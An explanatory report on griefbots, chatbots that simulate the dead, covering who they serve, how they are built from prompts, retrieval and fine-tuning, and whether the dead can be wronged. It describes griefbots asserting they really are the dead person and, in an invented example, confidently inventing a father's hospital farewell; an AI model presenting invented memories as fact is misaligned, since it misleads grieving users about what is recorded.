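# Chatbots that simulate the dead and what they should be aligned to

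## What are griefbots, and whose purposes could they serve?

A griefbot is an AI system that converses as, or about, a particular person who has died. It works from records the person left, such as text messages, letters or voice recordings, or from a description someone else writes. Most users are mourners. In September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer, used a website named Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of a liver disease eight years earlier at the age of 23. When he asked whether it was really her, the program replied, "Of course it is me! Who else could it be?" Barbeau typed back, "You died." Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints the exchange from Jason Fagone's 2021 story in the San Francisco Chronicle, with Fagone's notes on his reporting.

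The program's answer was false, but not clearly a fault. Barbeau had set the scene with a short text describing a conversation between himself and "Jessica's ghost", and a ghost would presumably insist on being Jessica. Whether the program should have answered that way depends on what it was for.

Researchers have not settled on a name for these systems. *Remember You* (2026), a study of how users reconstruct their memories of the dead, lists griefbot, deathbot and thanabot before choosing "deadbot"; another name is ghostbot. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies the field, says in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that the various names cover the same type of technology. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) distinguish two kinds. A griefbot is typically a chatbot that someone else builds after the death, using text the person left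 behind. A "generative ghost" always produces new material in character, so a user could ask it about events since the funeral, and it may also carry out tasks on its own. Both converse on behalf of a particular dead person, and this report calls both "griefbots".

Memorial pages and messages recorded before death are not griefbots, because they cannot reply. A chatbot that counsels the bereaved does reply, but it doesn't represent anyone who has died. The hardest case to classify is "Fredbot", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made from the papers of his late father, Fred. It counts as a griefbot because it converses, but it answers questions from Fred's descendants only with exact quotations from what Fred wrote. Most griefbots produce sentences that the dead person never wrote or said. They may do so in first-person mode, speaking as the dead person ("I miss you"), or in third-person mode,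 speaking about them ("she loved tulips").

### From private messages to a paragraph of description

In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017), Öhman and Floridi named the trade that includes griefbots the digital afterlife industry. The term covers any commercial production of goods or services that makes online use of "digital remains", the information that dead internet users leave behind. They sorted 72 products from 57 firms into four types. Information management services pass on or destroy a person's passwords and files. Posthumous messaging services deliver messages that the person prepared in life. Online memorial services provide a place to mourn. Re-creation services, which include griefbots, use personal data to generate new content that imitates how the dead person behaved towards others. Re-creation was a precarious business at the time. Virtual Eternity,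 which Öhman and Floridi describe as the first commercial project, started in 2012 and soon closed, having attracted only about 10,000 users.

The early griefbots that drew public attention were built by people who had technical skills and a private archive. After Roman Mazurenko, a young entrepreneur, was run over and killed by a car in Moscow in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda reread the thousands of messages they had exchanged since 2008. Her company was already developing a chat program. Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead* recounts that Kuyda also asked his friends and relatives for their messages, removed what was too personal, and had computer scientists help her build a bot from the rest. She then released it to the public, and Mazurenko's friends and family were divided about it. When doctors diagnosed the American journalist James Vlahos's father, John, with lung cancer in 2016,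 Vlahos recorded twelve long conversations with him for a planned commemorative book. He turned the 91,970 words of transcripts into a "Dadbot" with software designed for scripting fictional characters.

Project December needed far less. Jason Rohrer, a video game designer, connected a chat window to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, which had been trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Barbeau paid five dollars for an account. To create a character, he had to supply a sample of something the character might say and an introductory paragraph, and the model generated the rest. Finding a few of Pereira's old messages took him about a minute, and writing the paragraph took an hour. In it he gave her dates of birth and death, mentioned her belief in astrology and numerology, and wrote that she loved him very much.

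Project December users could make a griefbot of anyone they could describe, whereas Kuyda had needed an archive, engineers and the cooperation of other mourners. When Fagone prepared to print the introductory paragraph, Barbeau asked him to leave out one sentence so that readers couldn't paste the text into the site and make their own simulations of Jessica.

### Donor, holder, user, provider

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three groups of people affected by a griefbot. The "data donor" is the person it simulates, whether or not that person agreed to donate anything. The "data recipient" holds the donor's records after the death and can decide to build a griefbot from them; "data holder" is a plainer term, since the records may not have been given to them for this purpose. The "service interactant", or user, is the person who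 talks to the griefbot. The provider, the company that offers the service or the underlying model, is a fourth party.

One of the families invented to test the scheme shows why the roles need separate names. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a griefbot of himself with a fictional service named Stay and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users without asking them. After the funeral, both receive a link. Simon doesn't open it and gets a stream of reminders, some of them written by the griefbot itself. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, then draining, and eventually asks the company to switch the griefbot off. The company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance and the contract is with him.

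Henry is the donor, maker and customer here, and his children are only users, one of them against his will. If Henry had died without such a plan and Rebecca had uploaded his old messages, she would be the data holder, customer and user, and could presumably cancel when she liked, but Henry would have had no say. Morris and Brubaker call the first arrangement first-party creation and the second third-party creation. Simon is in a bad position under both. The scheme also has no role for a relative who supplies no data and never opens the chat, though that person may mind a great deal that the griefbot exists.

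### What "aligned to" means

In AI research, a system is aligned when its behaviour matches the aims somebody has for it, so calling a system aligned requires saying whose aims, or which aims, are meant. Developers shape a chatbot by choosing the text it learns from, the instructions it runs under and the replies its training rewards. Each choice presupposes some standard for a good reply, which is called the alignment target.

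Suppose a woman asks the griefbot of her father whether he was proud of her for leaving medical school. His messages to his brother show that he was disappointed and had decided never to tell her. A griefbot that served the dead man's wishes would keep his secret, perhaps by changing the subject. One that aimed at the truth about him would tell her that he was disappointed, or would at least not claim that he was proud. She most likely wants to hear "yes", and a griefbot aligned to the user's wants would say it. The user's welfare, meaning how her life goes, including her grief, is harder to judge from the question. The reply that serves it may depend on how long ago he died and what other support she has. The fifth possible target is the provider's revenue, which would favor whichever reply keeps her subscribed.

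Öhman and Floridi think the pursuit of revenue influences griefbots separately from what users want, even though people pay for what they like. They imagine two competing firms, one displaying the most accurate version of a dead person and the other the most "consumable" version, and they expect the second to win. They compare this to gravestone photographs, which seldom show anyone's last illness. This is a thought experiment without sales figures, and some buyers might pay extra for accuracy, but it does identify an interest that only the provider has.

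### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

Much depends on what counts as doing well after a death, and theories about this have changed. An influential idea in twentieth-century research was that mourners must cut their emotional attachment to the dead to move on. *Animal ethical mourning*, a paper on grief for animals, gives the technical term for this process, "decathexis". Dennis Klass and colleagues challenged this idea in the 1990s with the theory of continuing bonds. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide*, a systematic review, reports that they defined such a bond as the presence of an ongoing inner relationship with the person who died. The relationship changes form and does not have to end. *Still With Me?*, which tests a questionnaire for measuring these bonds, lists everyday examples such as telling stories about the dead, dreaming of them, keeping their possessions and speaking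 to them directly. On this view, it was not strange for Barbeau to want to talk to Pereira eight years after her death. But this does not show that griefbots are good for people. Researchers still dispute whether some bonds hold mourners back, and the definition concerns an *inner* relationship, whereas a company controls the griefbot's half of the conversation.

Prolonged grief disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for grief that stays intense and disabling long after most people's has eased. The American Psychiatric Association added it to its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, in March 2022, and explains the criteria in *Prolonged Grief Disorder*. The death must have occurred at least twelve months ago if the mourner is an adult, or six months ago if the mourner is a child or adolescent. The mourner must long for the dead person or be preoccupied with them, and must have had at least three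 of eight further symptoms nearly every day for the past month. The grief must also last longer than would be expected in the mourner's culture or religion. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, requires a minimum of six months and does not specify a number of further symptoms. In *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024) applied both sets of criteria to 1,062 bereaved people from a representative German sample, and found the disorder in 4.7 per cent under the DSM-5-TR and 5.4 per cent under the ICD-11.

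Some estimates are much higher. *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies and put the rate at about a quarter of people bereaved in those years. In *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, Eisma (2026) objects that at least ten of the 13 used convenience samples, which yield rates about three times as high as random samples do (16 per cent against 5). The reason is probably that people hit hard by a death are more willing to take part in research on grief. According to Eisma, representative samples give a rate of 3 to 4 per cent of bereaved adults. About one in twenty is therefore the safer estimate for bereaved people in general, but it may be too low for griefbot users, who also select themselves, perhaps for similar reasons.

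### Where the aims conflict

For many questions, the same reply satisfies the first four targets. If a grandson asks for his grandmother's soup recipe and she wrote it down, nobody has a reason to want anything but the recipe. But any two of the four can require different replies to other questions.

The dead person's wishes and the user's wants may conflict before a griefbot even exists. Öhman and Floridi cite a 2014 survey by Grimm and Chiasson in which most internet users preferred that their information be destroyed after their death. If a widow longs to hear from a husband who felt that way, she can have a griefbot of him only by overriding his wishes. The dead person's wishes conflict with the truth when someone plans a griefbot that will misrepresent their life to flatter them. A man who spent two years in prison, but always told his grandchildren that he had been at sea, might instruct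 his griefbot to keep telling them so.

In another story by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, the donor's wishes conflict with the user's welfare. Anna, who is dying, trains a griefbot to keep her eight-year-old son Sam company. When Sam speaks of her in the past tense, the griefbot corrects him and says that his mother will always be there. Later it begins to describe an in-person meeting, and Sam is confused. The griefbot is doing what Anna set it up to do, which was to keep her present in his life. But she wanted this for Sam's sake, so her wish now conflicts with her reason for it. Many wishes about griefbots are probably like this, and following them to the letter will sometimes defeat their purpose.

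Kuyda's bot shows how a faithful portrayal of the dead can conflict with what a user wants. An acquaintance asked it whether God and the soul exist, and it answered no, "only sadness". Sisto supposes that Mazurenko had indicated his atheism in his messages. If so, the reply was faithful to him, but a religious friend might have strongly preferred not to read it.

The conflict between truth and welfare is most painful after a suicide. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* notes that people bereaved in this way often struggle with guilt and with the question of why. A mother might ask her son's griefbot why he killed himself, and the record might include his last messages to a friend, which blamed her. Those messages may be a poor guide to what he thought of her over twenty years, so even a griefbot committed to the truth would have to decide how much weight to give what he wrote in his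 worst week. Whatever weight the messages deserve, her welfare could be a reason to withhold them.

Finally, a widower asks the griefbot of his wife never to mention that she is dead, and to wish him goodnight as she used to. He has said clearly what he wants. The American Psychiatric Association lists avoiding reminders of the death as a symptom of prolonged grief disorder, and one treatment it describes aims to help people accept that the loss is real. A week after the funeral, his request would worry few people. Two years later, if he has stopped seeing his friends, there might be reason to refuse the same request.

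## How does a griefbot produce what it says?

A typical griefbot combines a general-purpose language model with some material about one dead person. Before each reply, software assembles a text from the maker's instructions, some of that material and the conversation so far, and the model continues the text. Two sentences in the instructions would be enough to make a griefbot wish the widower goodnight and never mention his wife's death. Making it sound like her, or getting the facts of her life right, takes more work.

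### Gathering the material

CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026) described start-ups that work from emails, photos and voice recordings. The amount of material varies widely. DeepBrain AI's Re;memory service films and interviews customers for seven hours while they are alive, according to Morris and Brubaker. For Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), a journalist gave Project December about a dozen of a late father's emails and letters, plus a 100-word description. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a living volunteer from 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years.

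An archive needs cleaning before a model can use it. Guo and colleagues merged one person's messages if they were sent within two minutes of each other, paired them with replies using a five-minute window, and removed repetitive responses such as acknowledgements. This is sensible preparation, but it would make a griefbot less like a man who answered most things with "ok". Mourners also leave things out on purpose. One of the 26 users interviewed for *Remember You* gave her griefbot her grandmother's warm memories and illnesses but withheld anything that might shame the family. Some relationships also leave few records, and a couple who lived together for forty years may have texted each other mainly about shopping.

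### Prompt, retrieval and further training

The simplest method is to put a description of the dead person into the prompt, the text that the model continues. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants each described a dead relative or friend. A researcher gave the description to GPT-4, instructed it to reply either as the person or as a knowledgeable observer, and sent the lightly edited replies to the participant in a Zoom chat.

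A prompt like this can convey whatever the describer knows and thinks to write down, such as a nickname or a quick temper. The model's general training supplies the rest. The Scientific American journalist saw this in the phrase "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which is newspaper language, not the voice of a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. The chatbot can also repeat a short description too often. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tested four services on their own data. One researcher told the service You, Only Virtual, "You love your family dearly", and that refrain kept coming up in the conversation.

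The prompt also includes the user's own words. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) reprints an exchange in which the human calls the dead person "so encouraging and supportive" and the bot promises "encouragement and support". A mourner could easily mistake this repetition of their own words for recognition.

Retrieval makes a large archive usable by finding the passages that bear on each question. The software first converts every message into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the user's question too, and compares the question q with each message m by the cosine of the angle between them:

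cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

A result closer to 1 means a better match. Guo and colleagues' system copies the five best matches into the prompt and ignores anything that scores below 0.35. Retrieval can supply specific facts and opinions, often in the person's own words. But it can miss a message that discusses the subject in unexpected words, or return a sarcastic "brilliant" as praise.

Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the person's actual replies become more probable. Guo and colleagues found that retraining the whole model on the messages made it substantially worse, so they used a lighter technique called LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns a small correction BA, giving W + BA, where B and A are narrow tables with few numbers to learn. Training this way reproduced the volunteer's brevity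 and informal phrasing better than the volunteer's opinions, probably because a habit of style recurs in thousands of messages and an opinion may appear in only one. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated speakers in civic deliberation, found that models without fine-tuning needed detailed prompts to keep a speaker's identity, while fine-tuned models needed only simple ones.

Guo and colleagues asked each version what films or shows it liked. The fine-tuned model's answer was mysteries and science fiction. The answer from the model with retrieval was action and fantasy, and it included *The Lord of the Rings*. The answer from a combination of the two was science fiction, "like Interstellar". Each answer is believable, but they give different pictures of the volunteer's taste. Combined methods did better than the other versions with judges who knew the volunteer, but not as well as the volunteer's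 real answers.

### Voice, face and memory

A voice clone reads text aloud in a particular person's voice. It may need only a little recorded speech. Popular Science's *AI ethicists warn of ‘digital hauntings’ from dead loved ones* reports that Amazon showed Alexa's potential to mimic a dead relative from a short audio clip. Video adds a moving face. Voice and video make a griefbot more convincing but don't affect what it says. In 2025, an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead, addressed an Arizona court at the sentencing of the man who killed him. According to Scientific American, his family didn't trust generative AI to write the script. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote it herself, trying to say what her brother, who was more forgiving than she was, would have said.

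A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the provider also needs separate software to save transcripts, summaries or selected facts and add them to later prompts. One *Remember You* interviewee told her griefbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way". Her correction could influence the rest of that conversation, but it would carry over to later ones only if the software saved it. Another user, whose griefbot simulated his uncle, put its lapses down to his uncle's advanced age.

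Saved memory mostly adds the user's exchanges with the griefbot since the death, and nothing new about the person who died. If the software also saves the griefbot's replies, a detail the model made up in March can come back in June as a retrieved memory.

### Replaying and generating

Some services only play back recordings the person made while alive. HereAfter and Almaya, two of the services that Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tested, have customers record stories under headings such as childhood or work. After the death, AI finds a suitable recording and plays it. Séance AI and You, Only Virtual generate new replies instead. According to Scientific American, Kuyda's bot of Roman Mazurenko at first chose the most fitting sentence from his messages, and her team later enabled it to compose new messages in his style.

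A system that only replays recordings cannot attribute to the dead person a sentence they never said. It can still mislead by replaying a sentence in the wrong context. If the person said "I forgave him years ago" about a brother, the same recording would be a false answer to a question about a business partner. The system also can't answer questions about subjects the person never recorded anything on. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, accept that limitation. They think a griefbot should be "archivistic rather than generative", because invented memories could distort the dead person's identity and encourage users to become too attached.

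Customers may not know which kind they are buying. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, point out that companies can make the same promise of continuity whether they are marketing a person's preserved stories or fluent speech with no visible source.

### Three questions for a dead father

The following example is invented. Ruth has 9,000 messages that her father, Alun, a retired bus mechanic, sent to his family between 2011 and his death in 2023. She loads them into a griefbot that uses retrieval and speaks in first-person mode.

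A woman asks a griefbot of her father, Alun, how he met her mother. Alun told the story in a message in 2016, and the griefbot replies, "Holyhead, in the ferry queue. She'd lost her ticket, daft thing." Next she asks whether she should borrow money to buy an electric car. Alun never discussed that, but in 2014 he warned her brother never to borrow for something that loses value, and in 2021 he admired a neighbour's electric car. The griefbot replies, "Lovely cars, but don't borrow for one. Save up." Finally she asks what Alun said to his own father the last time he saw him. The griefbot replies, "Told him he'd done all right by us. He squeezed my hand," but the only related message is "Back from the hospital, home by nine."

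The ferry story comes from the archive, the advice about the car is a reasonable guess, and the farewell at the hospital is made up, but all three sound like Alun.

The reason lies in how the model builds a reply. It gives every possible next word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

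P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

When the context includes Alun's message about the ferry, "Holyhead" becomes by far the most likely place name. But "home by nine" alone doesn't make any particular farewell more likely, so the model uses patterns from the many accounts of dying fathers in its training text. In both cases, the model calculates how well a word continues the text, without separately checking whether the event happened.

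The confident tone comes from the instruction to speak as Alun and the samples of his blunt style, which shape every reply regardless of what the reply is based on. The real Alun would not have said that he had no record of his own conversation, so the griefbot would have to step out of character to admit the gap, and its instructions discourage that.

The difference often leaves a trace, but Ruth can't see it. If she put the hospital question to ten fresh copies of the griefbot, she would probably get several different farewells, but the same ferry queue every time. A provider could treat such variation as a warning sign, though an imperfect one, since a cliché can also recur every time. Something like the hospital case has already happened. In *Remember You*, a woman showed an old photograph to a griefbot of her grandmother. The griefbot described a windy day and an argument about a scarf,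 and the woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the system had invented it.

Ruth's griefbot already searches the archive, and it could also show her what it finds. The ferry story would appear with Alun's message and its date. The advice about the car would come with his two remarks and a label marking the rest as inference. Ruth might then notice that he gave the warning about borrowing when her brother was out of work, and decide that it didn't apply to her. The griefbot could also tell her that he had visited the hospital but left no account of what was said there.

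This works only if the software checks the reply against the source. Otherwise the model could write the same farewell and cite the message about getting home by nine, and the invention would look documented. A gap in the messages doesn't show that nothing happened, since Alun may have told someone about that evening over the phone. Even a correct citation proves only that he wrote something, and he may have embellished the ferry story over the years. Visible sources also fit more naturally with third-person mode ("he wrote in 2016 that...") than with a simulated father who cites his own messages. Some mourners would find the labels intrusive, and a provider that wanted to please them might hide the labels by default.

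### Morris and Brubaker's seven dimensions

How a griefbot gets its words is only part of its design. Morris and Brubaker set out seven further choices, which they call dimensions. The examples below are theirs, except the sentences about tulips, which are from Manning and colleagues.

| Dimension | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Created by the person or by others | HereAfter interviews customers about their own lives; Laurie Anderson worked with an Australian institute on a chatbot of her late partner, Lou Reed |
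| Deployment timeline | In use before death or only afterwards | An assistant that answers a busy professional's email in her style becomes a griefbot when she dies |
| Anthropomorphism | Presented as the person or as a representation of them | "I love tulips", or "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip" |
| Multiplicity | One version or several | A man's griefbot for his wife discusses his religious beliefs; the one for a work friend does not |
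| Cutoff date | Fixed or evolving | The griefbot of a dead child stays a child, or "ages" |
| Embodiment | Purely virtual, or with a physical or richly rendered body | A South Korean mother met a virtual-reality figure of her dead daughter |
| Representee type | Human or not | A griefbot represents a family pet or a service animal |

Some of these choices are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Anthropomorphism involves more than pronouns. Morris and Brubaker also include the tense in which a griefbot discusses the dead person, the name it goes by, and whether it may claim to be alive or to have a soul. There can be several versions of the same person without anyone planning it, for example when two sisters each build a griefbot of their mother from different letters. It is also hard to keep a griefbot fixed, because a new language model can produce different replies from the same letters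 and description. Project December has run on several models since 2020, according to Scientific American.

Griefbots could be embodied in stranger forms than robots and avatars. *Generative Horcrux* (2026) proposes a design workshop on which physical objects might carry an AI version of someone who has died. Some services are already for pets rather than people, and pet memorial and pet AI services made up 17 of the 93 systems that Shi and DiFranzo audited. Pets leave no messages, so every sentence attributed to one is invented.

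The seven dimensions don't capture what each statement is based on. Two griefbots could match on all seven even if one stayed close to the archive and the other invented farewells. Spitale and Germani partly fill this gap with a taxonomy of nine dimensions, including the source of the data, how closely the system imitates the person, and whether it clearly identifies itself as artificial.

### Griefbots that act

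Morris and Brubaker also expect some griefbots to be agents, which can carry out complex sequences of actions with little supervision. Technically this is a small step. The model produces a request in a set format, such as an instruction to send an email or make a payment, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. Morris and Brubaker imagine a dead author's griefbot that keeps writing books in the author's style and earns money for the descendants. Another might arbitrate when relatives disagree over what a will means. The most common generative ghosts are still chatbots, according to Manning and colleagues.

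A griefbot's wrong guess can do more harm if the griefbot can act as well as talk. If Alun's griefbot wrongly infers that he disapproved of loans, it gives Ruth bad advice, which she can ignore. If it also controlled money he had left for the family, the same inference could lead it to turn down her brother's request for help.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) proposes that people settle such matters in advance, in a will for an agent that will outlive them. An AI interviewer asks what the agent may say, how it may spend money, who it must not deal with, what it should remember or delete, when it should shut down, and what should happen when a future model behaves differently. It also looks for contradictory answers, such as a request that the agent stay silent but also console the person's mother, or a ban on handling money alongside duties that cost money.

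## Can a dead person be wronged by a simulation?

Anyone who writes a will for an AI agent assumes it will matter after they die whether others follow it. It may well matter to their family, but philosophers disagree about whether it can matter to the dead. If it can't, a griefbot that ignores the wishes of the person it simulates does not wrong that person.

An invented case helps compare the views. Irene, a retired piano teacher, had bowel cancer for three years and told only her son, Daniel. She told her sister and her former pupils that she had a bad back. After her death, Daniel builds a griefbot from the messages she sent him and shares the link with the family. Her sister asks it what Irene's last years were like, and it describes, in first-person mode, the operations and the colostomy bag. Everything it says is true, Daniel meant well, and Irene will never find out.

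### The argument that nobody can harm the dead

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) argued that death is nothing to us, because "when death is present, then we are not". He wanted to cure people of the fear of death, but his reasoning extends easily to whatever happens afterwards:

1. Irene is dead. She experiences nothing, and she no longer exists.
2. An event is bad for someone only if it affects their experience.
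3. An event is bad for someone only if they exist when it takes effect.
4. So nothing that the griefbot tells her sister is bad for Irene.

Either the experience requirement or the existence requirement is enough for the argument that the dead cannot be harmed, so anyone who thinks they can be has to refute both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), the experience requirement rests on Epicurus's hedonism, the view that only pleasant experiences are good in themselves and only painful ones bad. The existence requirement reflects what philosophers call the problem of the subject. A harm has to be a harm to somebody, and it is hard to say who that is after a death.

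In this debate, harming people means making their lives go worse, while wronging them means failing in a duty owed to them, which may not require harm. If Daniel promised to keep the cancer secret, perhaps he wronged his mother by breaking that promise, even if her life went no worse for it. But a sceptic will ask how he can owe anything to a person who no longer exists, which is the problem of the subject again.

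### Harms that nobody feels

Thomas Nagel rejected the experience requirement in a 1970 essay. He imagined a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Nagel thought this was a misfortune for the man even though he never learns of it. Discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and it would be odd to hold that betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes us unhappy.

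Nagel also observed that an event can be bad for people by depriving them of good things, as when someone lies unconscious through a celebration they would have enjoyed. This explains how dying could be bad for Irene, who lost whatever good years she had left. It doesn't explain how the griefbot could be bad for her, because the griefbot came too late to deprive her of any experience. The betrayed man is a better comparison. If Daniel had told the neighbours about the cancer while Irene was alive, and she had never found out that he told them, Nagel would say that he had harmed her. Nagel also applied this point to the dead, and counted breaking a deathbed promise as an injury to the dead man.

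That leaves the existence requirement. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, suggested in 1977 that some of a person's interests outlive them. If so, the griefbot could still damage Irene's interest in privacy. Critics replied that an interest has to belong to someone, and that on Feinberg's account this one belonged to no one. George Pitcher offered a better answer in 1984, which Feinberg adopted. On Pitcher's view, the victim is Irene as she was when alive, the woman who spent three years hiding her illness.

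On Pitcher's account, a later event can make something true of an earlier person without causing any change in them, so the griefbot does not have to affect the past. His example is that if the world were destroyed during the next president's term, it would already be true of the current president that he was the second-to-last. In the same way, the griefbot makes it true that the whole time Irene was telling people about her back, she was guarding a secret that her son would give away.

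David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) gives the fullest recent defence of the view that the dead can be wronged. Chan's (2023) review, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, sets out his argument in three steps. People can be harmed without feeling it. If so, frustrating a person's desires harms them. If frustrating desires is harmful, then an act after a person's death can harm them, because it can still frustrate a desire they had. Boonin then argues that such harms give us moral reasons not to cause them, and that the dead can therefore be wronged as well as harmed.

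Like Pitcher, Boonin takes the victim to be the person who was once alive. He compares desires with beliefs. If Irene believed in 2019 that it would snow on New Year's Day 2030, snow on that day would plainly make her belief true, whether or not she lived to see it. Her desire that her sister never learn about the cancer was also about the future, and the griefbot frustrates it just as a snowless New Year's Day would make her belief false.

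A sceptic can accept from the comparison that events after a person's death can frustrate their desires, but deny that this makes the person's life worse, just as a false belief about the weather doesn't. The argument therefore depends mostly on Boonin's second step, which needs some limits. Suppose Irene also wanted a former pupil to win a competition, and the pupil lost a month after her funeral. It's hard to believe that this made Irene's life worse. A defender could count only desires about a person's own life, which would include Irene's desire about her illness.

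Chan thinks the conclusion can hold without the claim about desires. Some philosophers hold that certain things, such as honest relationships, are good for people even if they don't want them. On this view, Irene's life might go worse because her son betrayed her confidence. Others would say that Daniel wronged her by breaking a promise, whether or not this harmed her.

### What each side has to accept

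Some modern sceptics are not hedonists. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that interests need somebody to whom things can matter, and nothing matters to the dead. Joan Callahan explained in 1987 that we feel otherwise because we picture dead people as they were, alive and capable of minding, and feel indignant on behalf of the person we picture. On her account, the feeling is sincere but isn't evidence of harm. James Stacey Taylor's 2012 book on posthumous harm goes further. He argues that events after people's deaths cannot affect them at all, so nobody can harm or wrong them, and he revises his views on taking organs from the dead accordingly.

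Sceptics can challenge Pitcher by imagining a second woman whose life was identical to Irene's until the day she died, but whose son never built a griefbot. Pitcher has to say that Irene's life went worse than this woman's, and was already going worse in 2019, when nothing distinguished them and the software didn't exist. A sceptic can say that being a woman whose secret later came out, like being the second-to-last president, is a fact about a person that needn't be a misfortune.

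The sceptics' position also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose Irene spent her last two days unconscious, with no chance of waking. Whether Daniel shared the griefbot on Monday, when she was alive, or on Wednesday, when she was dead, her experience would have been the same. A sceptic who relies only on the existence requirement must say that he could harm her on Monday but not on Wednesday, and it is strange that a two-day delay could make that difference. A hedonist can say that he harmed her on neither day, but must then also say that Nagel's betrayed man has lost nothing and that a voyeur who is never caught does his victim no harm.

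The idea that a life can go worse after it ends seems slightly easier to accept than the alternative. Anyone who thinks undiscovered betrayal is bad for the living needs a further reason to deny that betrayal after death can be bad for the person betrayed. The objection that the dead no longer exist to be harmed is also weaker if the victim is the person as they were when alive.

The dispute makes less difference in Irene's case than one might expect, because the sceptics also have reasons for Daniel to keep her secret. Her sister may be hurt to learn that Irene lied to her for three years. Partridge also thought that living people have an interest in a practice of honouring the wishes of the dead, because they will want their own wishes honoured. The disagreement has practical consequences when no living person is affected. If a company quietly builds a griefbot of a woman who died in 1998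 without family or friends, and uses it to test insulting jokes, Boonin can say that the company wronged her, whereas a sceptic can call this distasteful but not a wrong to her.

He would still have to say how much the wrong counts. According to Chan, Boonin suggests weighing reasons by the strength of the desires behind them and treating the dead much as we would treat the living in a similar case. She finds this too brief. Her example is the Paris Catacombs, where the city moved bones from overflowing cemeteries. The dead would plausibly have objected, but the living clearly benefited. Irene's case is easier because she worked hard to keep her secret, her sister asked about it only casually, and Daniel could have told the griefbot to avoid the subject.

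### Dignity and the informational corpse

Some writers try to protect the dead without first proving that anyone can harm them. In *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), Öhman and Floridi propose treating a person's digital remains as the remains of a body made of information. They had argued in an earlier paper that personal data is ours the way a body is, not the way a car is. On this view, information about us is part of us, so whoever alters it for profit interferes with us.

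Öhman and Floridi model their proposed regulation on the ethical code of the International Council of Museums. Museums also hold remains with no obvious owner and display them to the living, and the code requires them to respect human dignity. Öhman and Floridi see two advantages in the concept of dignity. It doesn't depend on whether the person is aware of how others treat them, and it applies to groups as well as individuals, which has helped First Nations peoples recover the remains of their ancestors. Respect for dignity forbids using a person's remains solely as a means to an end such as profit. The museum code also covers the sale of replicas, which must respect "the intrinsic value of the original object".

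They derive three minimum requirements from this. Firms should tell customers how their data may appear after they die. Firms should not depict people radically differently from the bot they signed up for. Users should upload only data that belongs to them personally, which rules out making a bot of a dead relative or friend.

The last requirement forbids Daniel's griefbot altogether, even if it never mentioned the cancer, and would have forbidden Kuyda's bot of Roman Mazurenko too. The museum analogy doesn't seem to support such a broad ban, since museums hold many remains that nobody donated, and the code covers how to treat them. It is also unclear whose data the messages are, because Irene sent them to Daniel and they are half of his own correspondence. The rule against using people solely as a means applies much better to a provider that sells advertising around Irene's voice than to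 a son who made no money and missed his mother.

A deeper difficulty is what dignity means here. Öhman and Floridi define it as remaining the master of one's own existence, but Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, doubts that the dead have enough control over their destinies for this to apply. One could reply that a corpse controls nothing, yet we still think it deserves respect. A sceptic can agree, but add that mistreating a corpse may be wrong because it shows contempt for human beings. The rule would then have a good basis, but Irene would still have no complaint of her own.

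Patrick Stokes, a philosopher at Deakin University, also draws the analogy with remains and is more willing to speak of the interests of the dead. In *Digital Remains*, a submission to a law reform inquiry in New South Wales, he notes that families do not inherit ownership of a relative's body, though they have limited rights to decide what happens to it. He thinks social media profiles should have a similar status, because they are part of how people are present to one another. A tax file number, by contrast, is only attached to a person and reveals nothing of what they were like. In a second submission, *Access to Digital Assets upon Death or Incapacity*, he finds good reasons to believe that the dead keep interests that others can violate, and sees no reason to exclude privacy. Other considerations can outweigh that interest, but it is hard to think of any that would in Irene's case.

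### Is a griefbot more like a body or an archive?

*From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) compares the coming market in digital remains with the trade in corpses for medical research in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A medical professor in Dublin told his students that they could legally take a body, but could be hanged for taking a stocking with it, because the law protected clothes as property. The story supports Stokes's point that ownership is the wrong concept for something so close to the person.

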